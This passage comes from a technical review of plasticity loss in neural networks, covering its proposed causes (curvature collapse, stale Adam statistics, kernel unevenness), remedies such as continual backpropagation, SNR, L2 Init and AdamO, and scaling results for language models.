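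The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction in weight space. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Lewandowski and colleagues measured the Hessian's effective rank at the start of each new task, estimating it from the gradients of individual examples because the full matrix is too large to compute. The effective rank fell as the networks lost plasticity on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so fewer directions had noticeable curvature.

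Prakash and colleagues call this spectral collapse and use a simplified network to explain why it slows learning. If a direction has curvature $\lambda$, then $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiply the error in that direction by $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$. They count a direction as fast if this factor is at most some small number $\gamma$, which requires approximately

$$\lambda \ge \frac{-\log\gamma}{\eta K}$$

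With 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.001$, a direction is fast if its curvature is at least 0.14. A network can learn a new task within its budget only if most of its initial error lies in fast directions. On ImageNet pairs, the ordinary network had many fast directions at task 50 but few by task 300, and networks with more curvature at the start of a task tended to reach higher accuracy.

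The new tasks don't seem to cause the collapse. Prakash and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits doesn't make any direction slower. They attribute the slow directions in real networks to training on earlier tasks. However, when their simplified network uses the squared-error loss, its curvature never changes during training, so it cannot lose plasticity, and they had to use a different loss to reproduce the decline.

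*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that training makes the loss landscape steeper for new tasks as well as for the current one. Both findings can be true, because this one mainly concerns the steepest direction. A very steep direction requires a low learning rate to avoid overshooting, which further slows progress in the flatter directions.

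### Outdated optimizer state

Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and a slower average $\hat v$ of their squares. Leaving out small constants, each weight changes by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. When a network has learned a task, its gradients are small, but they suddenly become large when the task changes. Suppose the gradient for one weight has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1. With Adam's usual settings, after ten steps $\hat m$ has reached 0.65, but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is still only 0.1. Adam therefore makes steps over six times as long as normal, just when the gradient is already least reliable.

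*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* describes a small network that diverged when the random labels of its digits changed, because Adam's running average of squared gradients, $\hat v$, was out of date. This killed most of the network's ReLU units, and it could no longer learn a task that a fresh network solved perfectly. Making $\hat v$ adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator of Adam's update prevented the divergence. But outdated averages cannot be the only cause, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer before every task and their language models still lost plasticity.

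### Several causes or one?

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues argue that plasticity loss has several independent causes whose effects add up. Changes in $z$ create dead and zombie units, growing weights make the network too sensitive or too rigid, and large targets leave one direction dominating the rest. They found that no treatment for a single cause was enough in every case, but combining layer normalization with a penalty on large weights nearly eliminated plasticity loss in their image classification tests, where accuracy tended to rise over 20 tasks.

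They also varied the speed of change by replacing different fractions of the labels at a time, while keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% caused a much faster decline. This agrees with Liu and Mou's results on gradual change.

Prakash and colleagues instead regard dead units, low rank and large weights as different aspects of spectral collapse. They point out that remedies designed for different problems all prevented it. However, the collapse could still be a common result of separate causes rather than the root cause. Their own method, which kept networks plastic in all four environments, supports a mixed view because it needed penalties on both low rank and large weights.

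### The neural tangent kernel

Training a network on one example usually changes its outputs for others too. The neural tangent kernel is a table of how strong this effect is for each pair of examples. Each entry compares two gradients, which show how the network's output for each example would change with every weight. If the gradients point in similar directions, raising one output also raises the other. If they are perpendicular, the outputs can change independently.

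Suppose a network gives one number for each of two photographs, and its kernel is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small gradient step changes the outputs by $-\eta K g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. If both outputs need to rise by the same amount, the two effects add up to 1.9. If one needs to rise and the other to fall by the same amount, the effects nearly cancel, leaving 0.1, so learning is 19 times slower. If the 0.9 were 1, the effects would cancel completely and the network couldn't separate the photographs.

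Lyle and colleagues computed kernels for networks that had lost plasticity in different ways, some by training on large targets and others by repeatedly memorizing random labels. In all of them, examples interfered with each other more than in a fresh network, so different causes of plasticity loss seem to lead to a similar final state. The kernel is also closely related to curvature. Prakash and colleagues show that a version of it weighted by the loss has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a standard approximation of the Hessian.

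In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) argue that plasticity depends on how even the kernel is. Its overall size matters little, because the learning rate can be adjusted to compensate. But if the kernel is uneven, the network learns much faster in some directions than in others. The fastest direction limits the learning rate, so the slowest ones hardly improve. They predict that a network will stay plastic if every layer passes on small changes without stretching or shrinking them much, a condition called dynamical isometry. A dead unit violates this condition by reducing changes to zero, and large weights can do so by amplifying them.

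No network can have a perfectly even kernel for all data. A network with a million weights can change at most a million outputs independently, so when there are more outputs than that, it cannot make some combinations of changes. An even kernel is also useful mainly before the next task is known. Once training starts, the network should become more responsive in the directions that the task requires.

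The two kernel-based accounts differ when learning slows by the same factor in all directions. Prakash and colleagues' count of fast directions would fall, because it assumes a fixed learning rate. According to Rosseau and colleagues, raising the learning rate would correct the slowdown. The kernel shrinks evenly in this way if all the weights in a normalized network grow equally. Lyle and colleagues found that, in practice, weights often grow at different rates in different layers, which a single learning rate cannot correct.

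### Predicting which networks can still learn

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, asked whether any of these measurements can predict how well a network will learn a new task. They define trainability as the fraction of the loss removed by a given number of gradient steps, and prove that a network can have nearly full rank and still make no progress.

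One proof for numerical targets uses a network whose output weights are all zero and whose representations distinguish most examples. With 100 examples, the effective rank is 98. But two examples have identical representations, and the task is to output 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 for everything else. The gradients from these two examples cancel exactly, and since the output weights are zero, the hidden layer receives no gradient either. The network stays stuck at any learning rate, whereas a sufficiently wide random network would very likely remove most of the loss in one step.

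The kernel in this example also has a rank of 98, so a high kernel rank doesn't guarantee learning either. The example does not refute Rosseau and colleagues, because the kernel is very uneven, with no response in some directions. It also fits Prakash and colleagues' condition, because the whole error lies in a direction that cannot improve. Counting the fast directions would not reveal the problem, because the count doesn't depend on what the new task requires.

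Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which does depend on the new task:

$$\text{readiness} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V}$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient on the new task, $L$ is the current loss and $V$ is how much the gradient varies between small batches. The first factor is large when the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second is close to 1 when gradients from different batches are similar. They prove that readiness guarantees a minimum average improvement from one step, provided the loss is smooth and the learning rate is low enough.

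They tested the measures on networks saved at different points in training, using the slowly changing bit strings and scrambled digits from Dohare and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which of two networks would improve more. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Measure | Bit strings, 1 step | Bit strings, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
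|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of representation | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Kernel rank | 76.5% | 77.9% | not computed | not computed |
| Hessian rank | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

On the digits, networks with more active units usually learned less, so the share of active units was a worse predictor than guessing. Hessian rank was better than guessing but less accurate than the rank of the representation, a simpler measure, which counts against curvature as a complete explanation. However, the researchers could only approximate the Hessian for the digit networks, which may have lowered its score.

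Readiness has an advantage because it uses the new task's labels and measures the gradient that training is about to follow. So it can't be computed until the new task is known, and it doesn't explain how earlier training made the gradient weak or noisy. The tests used small networks (two hidden layers of five units each for the bit strings, and three layers of 100 units each for the digits) and did not include reinforcement learning.

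## Which methods keep a network able to learn?

Researchers have tried to preserve plasticity by resetting units, restricting weights, adding noise and changing the network's design. In small networks, several of these methods keep accuracy high over hundreds or thousands of tasks. There is much less evidence that they work in large models.

### Continual backpropagation

The simplest reset gives a whole network, or its last layers, new random weights. This helped the agents Nikishin and colleagues studied because a replay buffer kept the agents' past experience. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent with little or no buffer would lose everything it had learned. Their method, continual backpropagation, replaces only a few units at a time, selecting those that contribute least to the next layer.

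After each gradient step, the algorithm updates a utility score $u_i$ for every hidden unit:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 currently contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A previous score of 0.1 would rise only to 0.102, so a single unusual input makes little difference. A unit gets a low score if it is rarely active or its outgoing weights are small.

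The algorithm then does the following in each layer:

1. It adds one to every unit's age and counts the units whose age exceeds a limit called the maturity threshold.
2. It multiplies this count by the replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the eligible unit with the lowest utility, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
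4. It sets the unit's age and utility to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

With 2,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the number of units due for replacement grows by 0.2 per step, so the algorithm replaces one unit every five steps. Dohare and colleagues usually replaced units much more slowly. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced one unit about every 200 steps.

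A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change what the network computes. Zero weights also give the unit a utility of zero, so the algorithm would immediately replace it again without the maturity threshold. The threshold gives gradient descent time to make the unit useful. It was 100 updates in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 one.

On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet categories, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network, so the earlier tasks had made learning faster. It also eliminated the decline in the experiment that added five CIFAR-100 categories at a time. With the simulated robots, it also needed a small penalty on large weights, because otherwise the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

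The utility score reflects only recent data. A unit that was essential for an old task can score low during the current one, and replacing it would erase part of what the network had learned. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address forgetting and suggest a utility score that also reflects older data.

### Finding the units that have stopped working

Continual backpropagation replaces units at a steady rate, even if all are useful. ReDo ("recycling dormant neurons"), by Sokar and colleagues, resets only dormant units. At regular intervals, it gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A dormancy threshold of zero would reset only silent units and leave the network's output unchanged, but Sokar and colleagues got better results with 0.1.

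On 17 Atari games, with four times DQN's usual number of updates per step, ReDo scored higher than either weight decay or periodic resets of whole layers. In a preliminary test on the ant-like robot, Dohare and colleagues found that PPO with ReDo and a penalty on large weights did much better than standard PPO. However, the combination's performance still declined over time, and it did worse than PPO with the penalty alone.

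Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, argue that a single standard of inactivity for all units is a mistake, because healthy units fire at very different rates. Their method, SNR, records how many examples usually pass between one firing of a unit and the next. It resets the unit when the current gap $a$ is improbably long for that particular unit:

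$$P(A \ge a) \le \eta$$

Here $A$ is the unit's usual gap, estimated from its own history, and $\eta$ is a small threshold. With $\eta = 0.01$, the algorithm resets a unit that fires at random on half of all examples after about 7 silent examples, and a unit that fires on 1% of examples after about 460. If the limit were 100 examples for both, the algorithm would be slow to notice that the first unit had died, while the second would have a 37% chance of staying silent through any given 100 examples even when healthy.

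Farias and Jozefiak prove that a rule of this form best balances the risks of resetting live units, missing dead ones, and acting late. The proof assumes that a unit fires independently on each example and that delay does more harm in units that fire more often. To compare the rule with ReDo, they simplify ReDo so that it resets only units that have been completely silent.

Any reset discards the unit's incoming weights. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) argues that this destroys learned information. It proposes shifting the inputs to the activation functions instead, so that firing rates stay balanced. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted sum is always between −3 and −1, adding 2 to it would make the unit fire on some examples again without changing its weights. The paper reports better results than earlier methods.

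### Penalties on weights

L2 regularization, also known as weight decay, adds the penalty $\lambda\sum w^2$ to the loss. With plain gradient descent, this shrinks every weight by a constant fraction at each step, in addition to the usual update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01 and a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.0005, each step removes 0.001% of each weight. A weight that the current task doesn't use would fall to 37% of its size after 100,000 steps, while the gradient keeps restoring the weights the task does use.

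L2 regularization was enough for the ImageNet pairs, but when Dohare and colleagues scrambled the pixels in images of digits, it only slowed the loss of plasticity. The weights stayed small, but the number of dead units kept rising. This makes sense because halving all of a dead unit's incoming weights halves its weighted sum, which stays negative. In reinforcement learning, a strong penalty can also limit what an agent learns. PPO with L2 regularization avoided a decline only when the penalty was so strong that the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

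Another penalty, $\lambda\sum (w - w_0)^2$, known as L2 Init or regenerative regularization, pulls each weight toward its initial value $w_0$ instead of toward zero. When a unit dies and stops receiving a gradient from the task, the penalty gradually restores its initial weights, with which it probably fired on some inputs. The method requires storing a copy of the initial weights. Rosseau and colleagues also point out that good solutions may lie far from those weights, though they expect this to matter less in wide networks.

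Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range, say −0.1 to 0.1. After each training step, it moves any weight outside the range back to the nearest end. It leaves weights inside the range alone, whereas L2 regularization constantly shrinks all of them. Clipping stops weights from growing without limit, but it cannot revive a dead unit whose weights are already within the range.

### Spectral regularization and AdamO

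Weights can have a reasonable overall size and still distort the signals that pass through them. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix show how much it stretches or shrinks signals in a set of perpendicular directions. If a layer with two inputs and two outputs has singular values of 1.4 and 0.2, the average of their squares is (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1, so a method that controls only the overall size of the weights would not correct the problem. But signals in one direction shrink to a fifth of their size, and so do the gradients that pass back along it.

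Spectral regularization, which Rosseau and colleagues attribute to work led by Lewandowski, pushes each layer's largest singular value toward 1. In this example, it would lower the 1.4 but leave the 0.2 alone. Rosseau and colleagues instead push all the singular values $\sigma_i$ toward 1, with the penalty

$$\|W^\top W - I\|^2 = \sum_i (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty here is 0.96² + 0.96² ≈ 1.84, and both singular values have to change to reduce it. This keeps each layer close to dynamical isometry, the condition that they link to plasticity, at least as far as the weights are concerned. The activation functions can still distort the signals.

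Adam would interfere with this penalty if it received the penalty's gradient together with the gradient of the task, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Rosseau and colleagues therefore designed AdamO, an optimizer that applies the penalty separately:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}} - \alpha\lambda\, r$$

The averages $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ contain only task gradients, and $r$ is the gradient of the penalty. In the experiments, this added a few percent to training time and 4–5% to memory use.

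The penalty can also revive dead units without drawing new random weights. It is low when the units' incoming weight vectors are roughly perpendicular to each other. As the task changes the weights of active units, the penalty rotates those of the dead units, which may make their weighted sums positive again for some inputs. Rosseau and colleagues found that dormant units became less common.

The researchers tested AdamO on up to 1,000 image tasks in a row. It beat the other methods when they scrambled pixels or assigned random labels, and by a smaller margin when they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-100 categories. They also trained PPO on four miniature Atari games in 20 cycles. The standard agent gradually lost its ability to learn the games, while the agent with AdamO performed consistently. The penalty worked for a fairly broad range of strengths, but too strong a penalty interfered with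 learning the task.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed shrink and perturb to reduce the harm done by a warm start. It multiplies every weight by a number $p$ slightly or well below 1 and adds a little random noise $\epsilon$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = p\,w_{\text{old}} + \epsilon$$

Halving all the weights in a three-layer ReLU network without constant terms makes its outputs an eighth as large. The category with the highest output stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* notes that this doesn't hold when the network has to predict numbers, because shrinking the outputs makes the predictions wrong. Adding noise to the weights can make dead units fire again and makes similar units less alike.

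Dohare and colleagues shrank the weights slightly and added a little noise to them at every step. This almost completely prevented the loss of plasticity on scrambled digits, but only reduced it on CIFAR-100, and with the ant-like robot it was not clearly better than L2 regularization. Too much noise made the loss much worse, and too little had no effect. The noise disturbs every weight, including the useful ones, whereas continual backpropagation applies randomness only to the units that contribute least.

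### Changes to the architecture

In small tests, *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* found that designs that smooth the loss landscape, such as layer normalization, preserved plasticity best, sometimes helping more than resetting the last layer. But a similar technique, online normalization, improved Dohare and colleagues' networks at first and later made their decline steeper. Juliani and Ash found that layer normalization prevented the decline in training rewards in their mazes but did not reliably help on unseen mazes. When the pixels were scrambled, it did worse on unseen mazes than no remedy. Adding L2 Init or a mild form of shrink and perturb solved both problems.

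Normalization may fail on its own because a normalized network's effective learning rate falls as its weights grow. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues combined normalization with L2 regularization, which limits that growth. They also tried holding the weights at their initial length, but this slowed learning.

Some activation functions are less prone to dormancy than ReLU. *NeuMoSync* (2026) lists two in its comparison of methods. PReLU is a leaky ReLU in which each unit learns its own multiplier for negative sums. Concatenated ReLU turns each sum $z$ into two outputs, $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$. One of them is active unless $z$ is zero, but the next layer has twice as many inputs. But when Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU with another activation function, the number of dormant units fell only slightly.

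To deal with the problem of large targets described earlier, Lyle and colleagues changed the output layer to predict probabilities for a grid of values instead of a single number. For example, if the grid has points at 10 and 20, the network represents a target of 13 by giving 10 a probability of 70% and 20 a probability of 30%. This seemed to eliminate the loss of plasticity in a simple reinforcement learning task with large predicted rewards.

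Plasticity injection adds new weights to a network, or to its last layers, without changing its current behaviour. It freezes the old part $f_{\text{old}}$ and adds two fresh copies with identical random weights:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{copy}}(x)$$

At first the copies cancel out, so the output stays the same. Training then changes only $f_{\text{new}}$, which starts with the plasticity of a fresh network. Each injection makes the network larger and slower to run. The method is also useful for diagnosis. If an agent has stopped improving and starts improving again after an injection, a loss of plasticity was probably holding it back.

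### Comparisons between the methods

Farias and Jozefiak compared seven remedies on four series of tasks. The networks had to classify digits with scrambled pixels (2,400 tasks), memorize random labels for digits (100 tasks) or for CIFAR-10 photographs (50 tasks), or tell two ImageNet classes apart (500 tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last tenth of the tasks, averaged over five runs with Adam as the optimizer.

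| Method | Scrambled digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, photographs | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 58.1 |
| SNR | 88.9 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 84.7 |
| L2 Init | 88.3 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 82.7 |
| Shrink and perturb | 87.6 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 81.4 |
| L2 regularization | 87.6 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| Continual backpropagation | 87.6 | 94.8 | 33.1 | 81.8 |
| ReDo | 84.6 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 80.3 |
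| Layer normalization | 66.2 | 11.3 | 95.5 | 65.1 |

SNR came first or tied for first on every task, but L2 Init, which only adds a term to the loss, was never more than about two points behind. The ranking also depended on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, continual backpropagation reached 96.1% on the randomly labeled photographs instead of 33.1%, and ReDo came second on the ImageNet pairs with 86.9%.

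These figures mostly measure trainability. In a separate test with unseen scrambled digits, an ordinary network scored 90.0%, L2 regularization 93.0%, shrink and perturb 93.1%, and SNR and L2 Init both 93.2%. Using one of these methods therefore mattered much more than which one was used.

SNR needs little tuning. Its accuracy usually changed by no more than two percentage points across the settings that were best for different tasks. Making L2 Init, shrink and perturb or continual backpropagation ten times stronger than the best setting could lower accuracy by over 70 points. On scrambled digits, plain L2 regularization scored 82% at its best strength, 79% at ten times that strength and 11% at a hundred times. Developers can search for a good setting in a short experiment, but a system that learns for years may meet tasks for which that setting works poorly.

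Most of these comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method, which usually wins. ReDo did best in tests by Sokar and colleagues, who introduced it, but not in those by Dohare and colleagues or Farias and Jozefiak. The differences may partly reflect how carefully each group tuned the competing methods, so a small margin is weak evidence that one method is better.

Simple combinations have often matched more specialized algorithms. On Lyle and colleagues' image tasks, layer normalization combined with L2 regularization did at least as well overall as any other method they tried, including ReDo, a penalty on large gradients and an optimizer that accounts for curvature. They left ReDo out of their tests on residual networks because it cannot correct signal flow that is poor from the start. Rosseau and colleagues cite a similar result for normalize-and-project, which uses layer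 normalization and regularly returns the weights to their initial overall size. Adding ReDo, L2 Init or shrink and perturb to a network that already used normalize-and-project made almost no difference, which suggests that these methods largely fix the same problem.

Methods that work on images don't always work in reinforcement learning. Juliani and Ash found that several of them failed with PPO, and that some did worse than using no method at all. Only the methods they call regenerative, such as L2 Init and a mild form of shrink and perturb, helped consistently, both in simple mazes and in harder games.

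### Does lasting plasticity require randomness?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component." They observe that a network starts with diverse random weights and loses this diversity as it trains, so they argue that something must keep renewing it. Continual backpropagation and shrink-and-perturb both renew it.

Their own results don't fully support the claim. L2 regularization adds no randomness, yet it prevented the decline on ImageNet pairs, and Lyle and colleagues found that combining it with layer normalization worked. AdamO and L2 Init also preserved plasticity without adding new random weights, although L2 Init repeatedly uses the random weights the network started with. The networks that kept their plasticity and those that lost it all trained on examples in random order, so random ordering alone doesn't explain the difference.

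There is better evidence that randomness can help. On scrambled digits, the two methods with a random component did better than L2 regularization and had fewer dead units. Farias and Jozefiak also prove that if an adversary chooses the target for a single ReLU unit after seeing the unit's initial weights, gradient descent can remain stuck with a large error, even with L2 regularization. With resets, the average excess error falls toward zero as training continues. But their proof uses an idealized reset rule, and real tasks aren't usually chosen to defeat a particular network.

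The gradient of the current task is probably not enough to keep a network able to learn, because it disappears when a unit dies. Something else has to change the unit's weights or its inputs. A random reset can do this, and so can a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their initial values or keeps them perpendicular to those of other units.

### Transformers and larger models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate ordinary layers of units with attention layers. An attention layer determines how much the model's representation of each word draws on the other words in the text. It has weights but no units of the kind that ReDo or SNR can reset.

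Farias and Jozefiak trained a small transformer on text from *The Tempest*, randomly reassigning its vocabulary for each of 500 tasks. They also trained a vision transformer with 5.3 million parameters on ImageNet pairs. The table gives average results on the last 50 tasks.

| Method | Shakespeare, loss (lower is better) | ImageNet pairs, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.01 | 64.3% |
| SNR | 3.02 | 65.5% |
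| Continual backpropagation | 2.94 | 70.4% |
| ReDo | 2.81 | 63.8% |
| L2 Init | 1.53 | 92.0% |
| L2 regularization | 0.31 | 81.4% |
| SNR with L2 regularization | 0.26 | 87.3% |
| SNR with L2 regularization of attention only | 0.09 | 93.4% |

Resets alone did little because the weights in the attention layers kept growing. Penalties worked much better. Some units still died with L2 regularization, and adding SNR improved the results further. Shrink and perturb did well in the simpler networks but reached only 54.6% on the ImageNet pairs, which was worse than using no remedy.

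Resets may help larger networks more. When Farias and Jozefiak made the Shakespeare model 16 times larger and gave it more text, 33% of its units were inactive at any one time with L2 regularization alone, compared with 0.06% in the small model. Adding SNR cut this share to almost zero and the loss on the last tasks from 0.41 to 0.33. Their largest version had 5.1 million parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary. It ran for only 50 tasks, and SNR lowered its average loss from 0.468 to 0.458.

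Rosseau and colleagues tested AdamO on a transformer with only four blocks. Training with AdamO stayed stable at learning rates that made ordinary training deteriorate, but they describe the result as preliminary and say larger models still need thorough study.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models with up to 314 million parameters, again not counting the vocabulary. The models used layer normalization and weight decay, much like the combination that had worked for Lyle and colleagues, but they still lost plasticity after long training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Cho and colleagues tested a method for preserving both plasticity and old knowledge in models with more than a billion parameters. That study measured plasticity over only eight tasks, which may be too few for even small networks to lose it. Farias and Jozefiak point out that longer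 tests are hard to speed up with more hardware, because the model has to learn the tasks one after another.

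## Do large language models lose plasticity?

Language models with up to 314 million parameters gradually get worse at learning a new language if training goes on long enough. The effect is small and starts later in larger models. Models with one billion parameters or more can become harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining, but much of that problem is forgetting.

### Eight languages in rotation

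The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco. They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the weights that represent the vocabulary). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before returning to English with new text. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

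The Vietnamese probe described earlier followed each cycle and also used 5 billion tokens. The researchers measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and scored each model by the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average loss during the probe. Lower scores are better, and a model that learns quickly scores better than one that reaches the same final loss more slowly.

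At first, training on the other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. The 53-million-parameter model's score improved by 0.5% and the largest model's by more than 1.5%. The trend then reversed, with the two smallest models starting to get worse right after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh.

These changes are small. In the smallest model, probe results differed by 1.7% depending on whether the last language before the probe was English or Russian. To locate the turning points, the researchers therefore used only probes that followed Chinese, German or Russian, and averaged neighbouring results.

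A model that has passed its turning point learns less well than it did at its best, but it can still learn better than it did early in training. The 27-million-parameter model learned best after about 80 billion tokens. Its score then declined, but it didn't fall back to the level it had reached after the first cycle until 320 billion tokens.

The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, to test whether the abrupt switches caused the decline. These models eventually got worse too. The 27-million-parameter model returned to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were switched, so mixing them may have slowed the decline. But the starting levels were measured at different points, after 5 billion tokens in the mixed runs and 40 billion in the others.

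Repeated text may have contributed to the decline late in the longest runs, because 48 cycles require 240 billion tokens of each language and each training set contained only 100 billion. However, every model reached its turning point within the first 15 cycles, which require at most 75 billion.

### A scaling law for the turning point

The table shows when each model performed best and the prediction of a formula that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted to the eight results. Each task is 5 billion tokens of one language.

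| Parameters (millions) | Turning point (tasks) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 6,100 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 2,500 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 2,900 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 2,300 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 5,000 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 3,200 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 2,900 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 1,900 | 138 |

The formula is a power law, where $T$ is the number of tasks before the decline and $P$ is the number of parameters without embeddings:

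$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Because the exponent is less than 1, doubling the size of a model multiplies $T$ by only about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, so $T$ is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters and 60 trillion for 70 billion. The number of tokens per parameter falls from about 1,800 to 1,290 and then 860, so a larger model would start to decline after less training relative to its size. Zyphra's summary of the study, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, concludes that adding parameters may be an inefficient way to prevent plasticity loss.

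All three of these sizes are far outside the range of the data. A model with 70 billion parameters is more than 200 times as large as the largest one in the experiment. The researchers also fitted a straight line and a logarithmic curve, which give very different answers at that distance:

| Parameters | Power law | Straight line | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.9 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
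| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 13 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 126 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

The power law was the most accurate when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its turning point from the others. Its typical error was 18 tasks, compared with 25 for the logarithmic curve and 31 for the straight line. This is a reason to prefer the power law within the measured range, but eight points are too few to show which curve holds for models hundreds of times larger.

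Even if a power law is the right kind of formula, its exponent is uncertain. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 and is less than two standard errors from 1, the value at which the turning point would be proportional to model size. Lowering or raising the exponent by one standard error, while keeping the curve close to the data, changes the prediction for 70 billion parameters to about 28 trillion or 130 trillion tokens. The evidence for an exponent below 1 also depends heavily on the smallest and largest models. A fit to only the six models in between would give about 1.1, which would mean that larger models can train on more tokens per parameter before reaching the turning point.

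The experiment therefore gives good evidence that larger models decline later. It gives much weaker evidence that the benefit of adding parameters diminishes.

### Changes inside the models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a measurement that would explain the decline and did not find one. The average size of the weights tended to grow, as in many networks that lose plasticity. But the 53-million-parameter model kept getting better at learning Vietnamese between the first and seventh cycles, while its weights were growing. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after its decline had begun.

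Dormant units became more common in both models and were concentrated in particular layers. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth of nine layers were dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units did not increase after the fifth cycle, even though the model continued to get worse.

The researchers also examined the attention layers. Each of these layers contains several attention heads, which separately decide how much weight to give to each earlier token. If a head gives token $i$ a share $p_i$ of its attention, the entropy of its attention is

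$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A head that puts all its attention on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 6.9. The researchers called a head collapsed if its average entropy was below 10% of the maximum and lazy if it was above 90%. A collapsed head attends to only a few positions, often including a special token at the start of the text. A lazy head mostly averages over the text, so it can't pick out the information a particular word requires.

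Whole layers sometimes collapsed or became lazy. The first layer of the 12-million-parameter model increasingly collapsed, and the last layer of the 106-million-parameter model became lazy. The last layer of the 53-million-parameter model collapsed for several cycles but then recovered. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model but less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads became more common before the 106-million-parameter model declined but after the 12-million-parameter model did, so they can't be what causes the decline in every model.

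A developer therefore can't yet rely on any of these measurements to tell when a language model is losing plasticity. *Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes another measure, how much a network can lower its loss on random labels, and reports that it predicts later performance better than existing measures do. It would be useful to test this measure on the checkpoints from the language experiment.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

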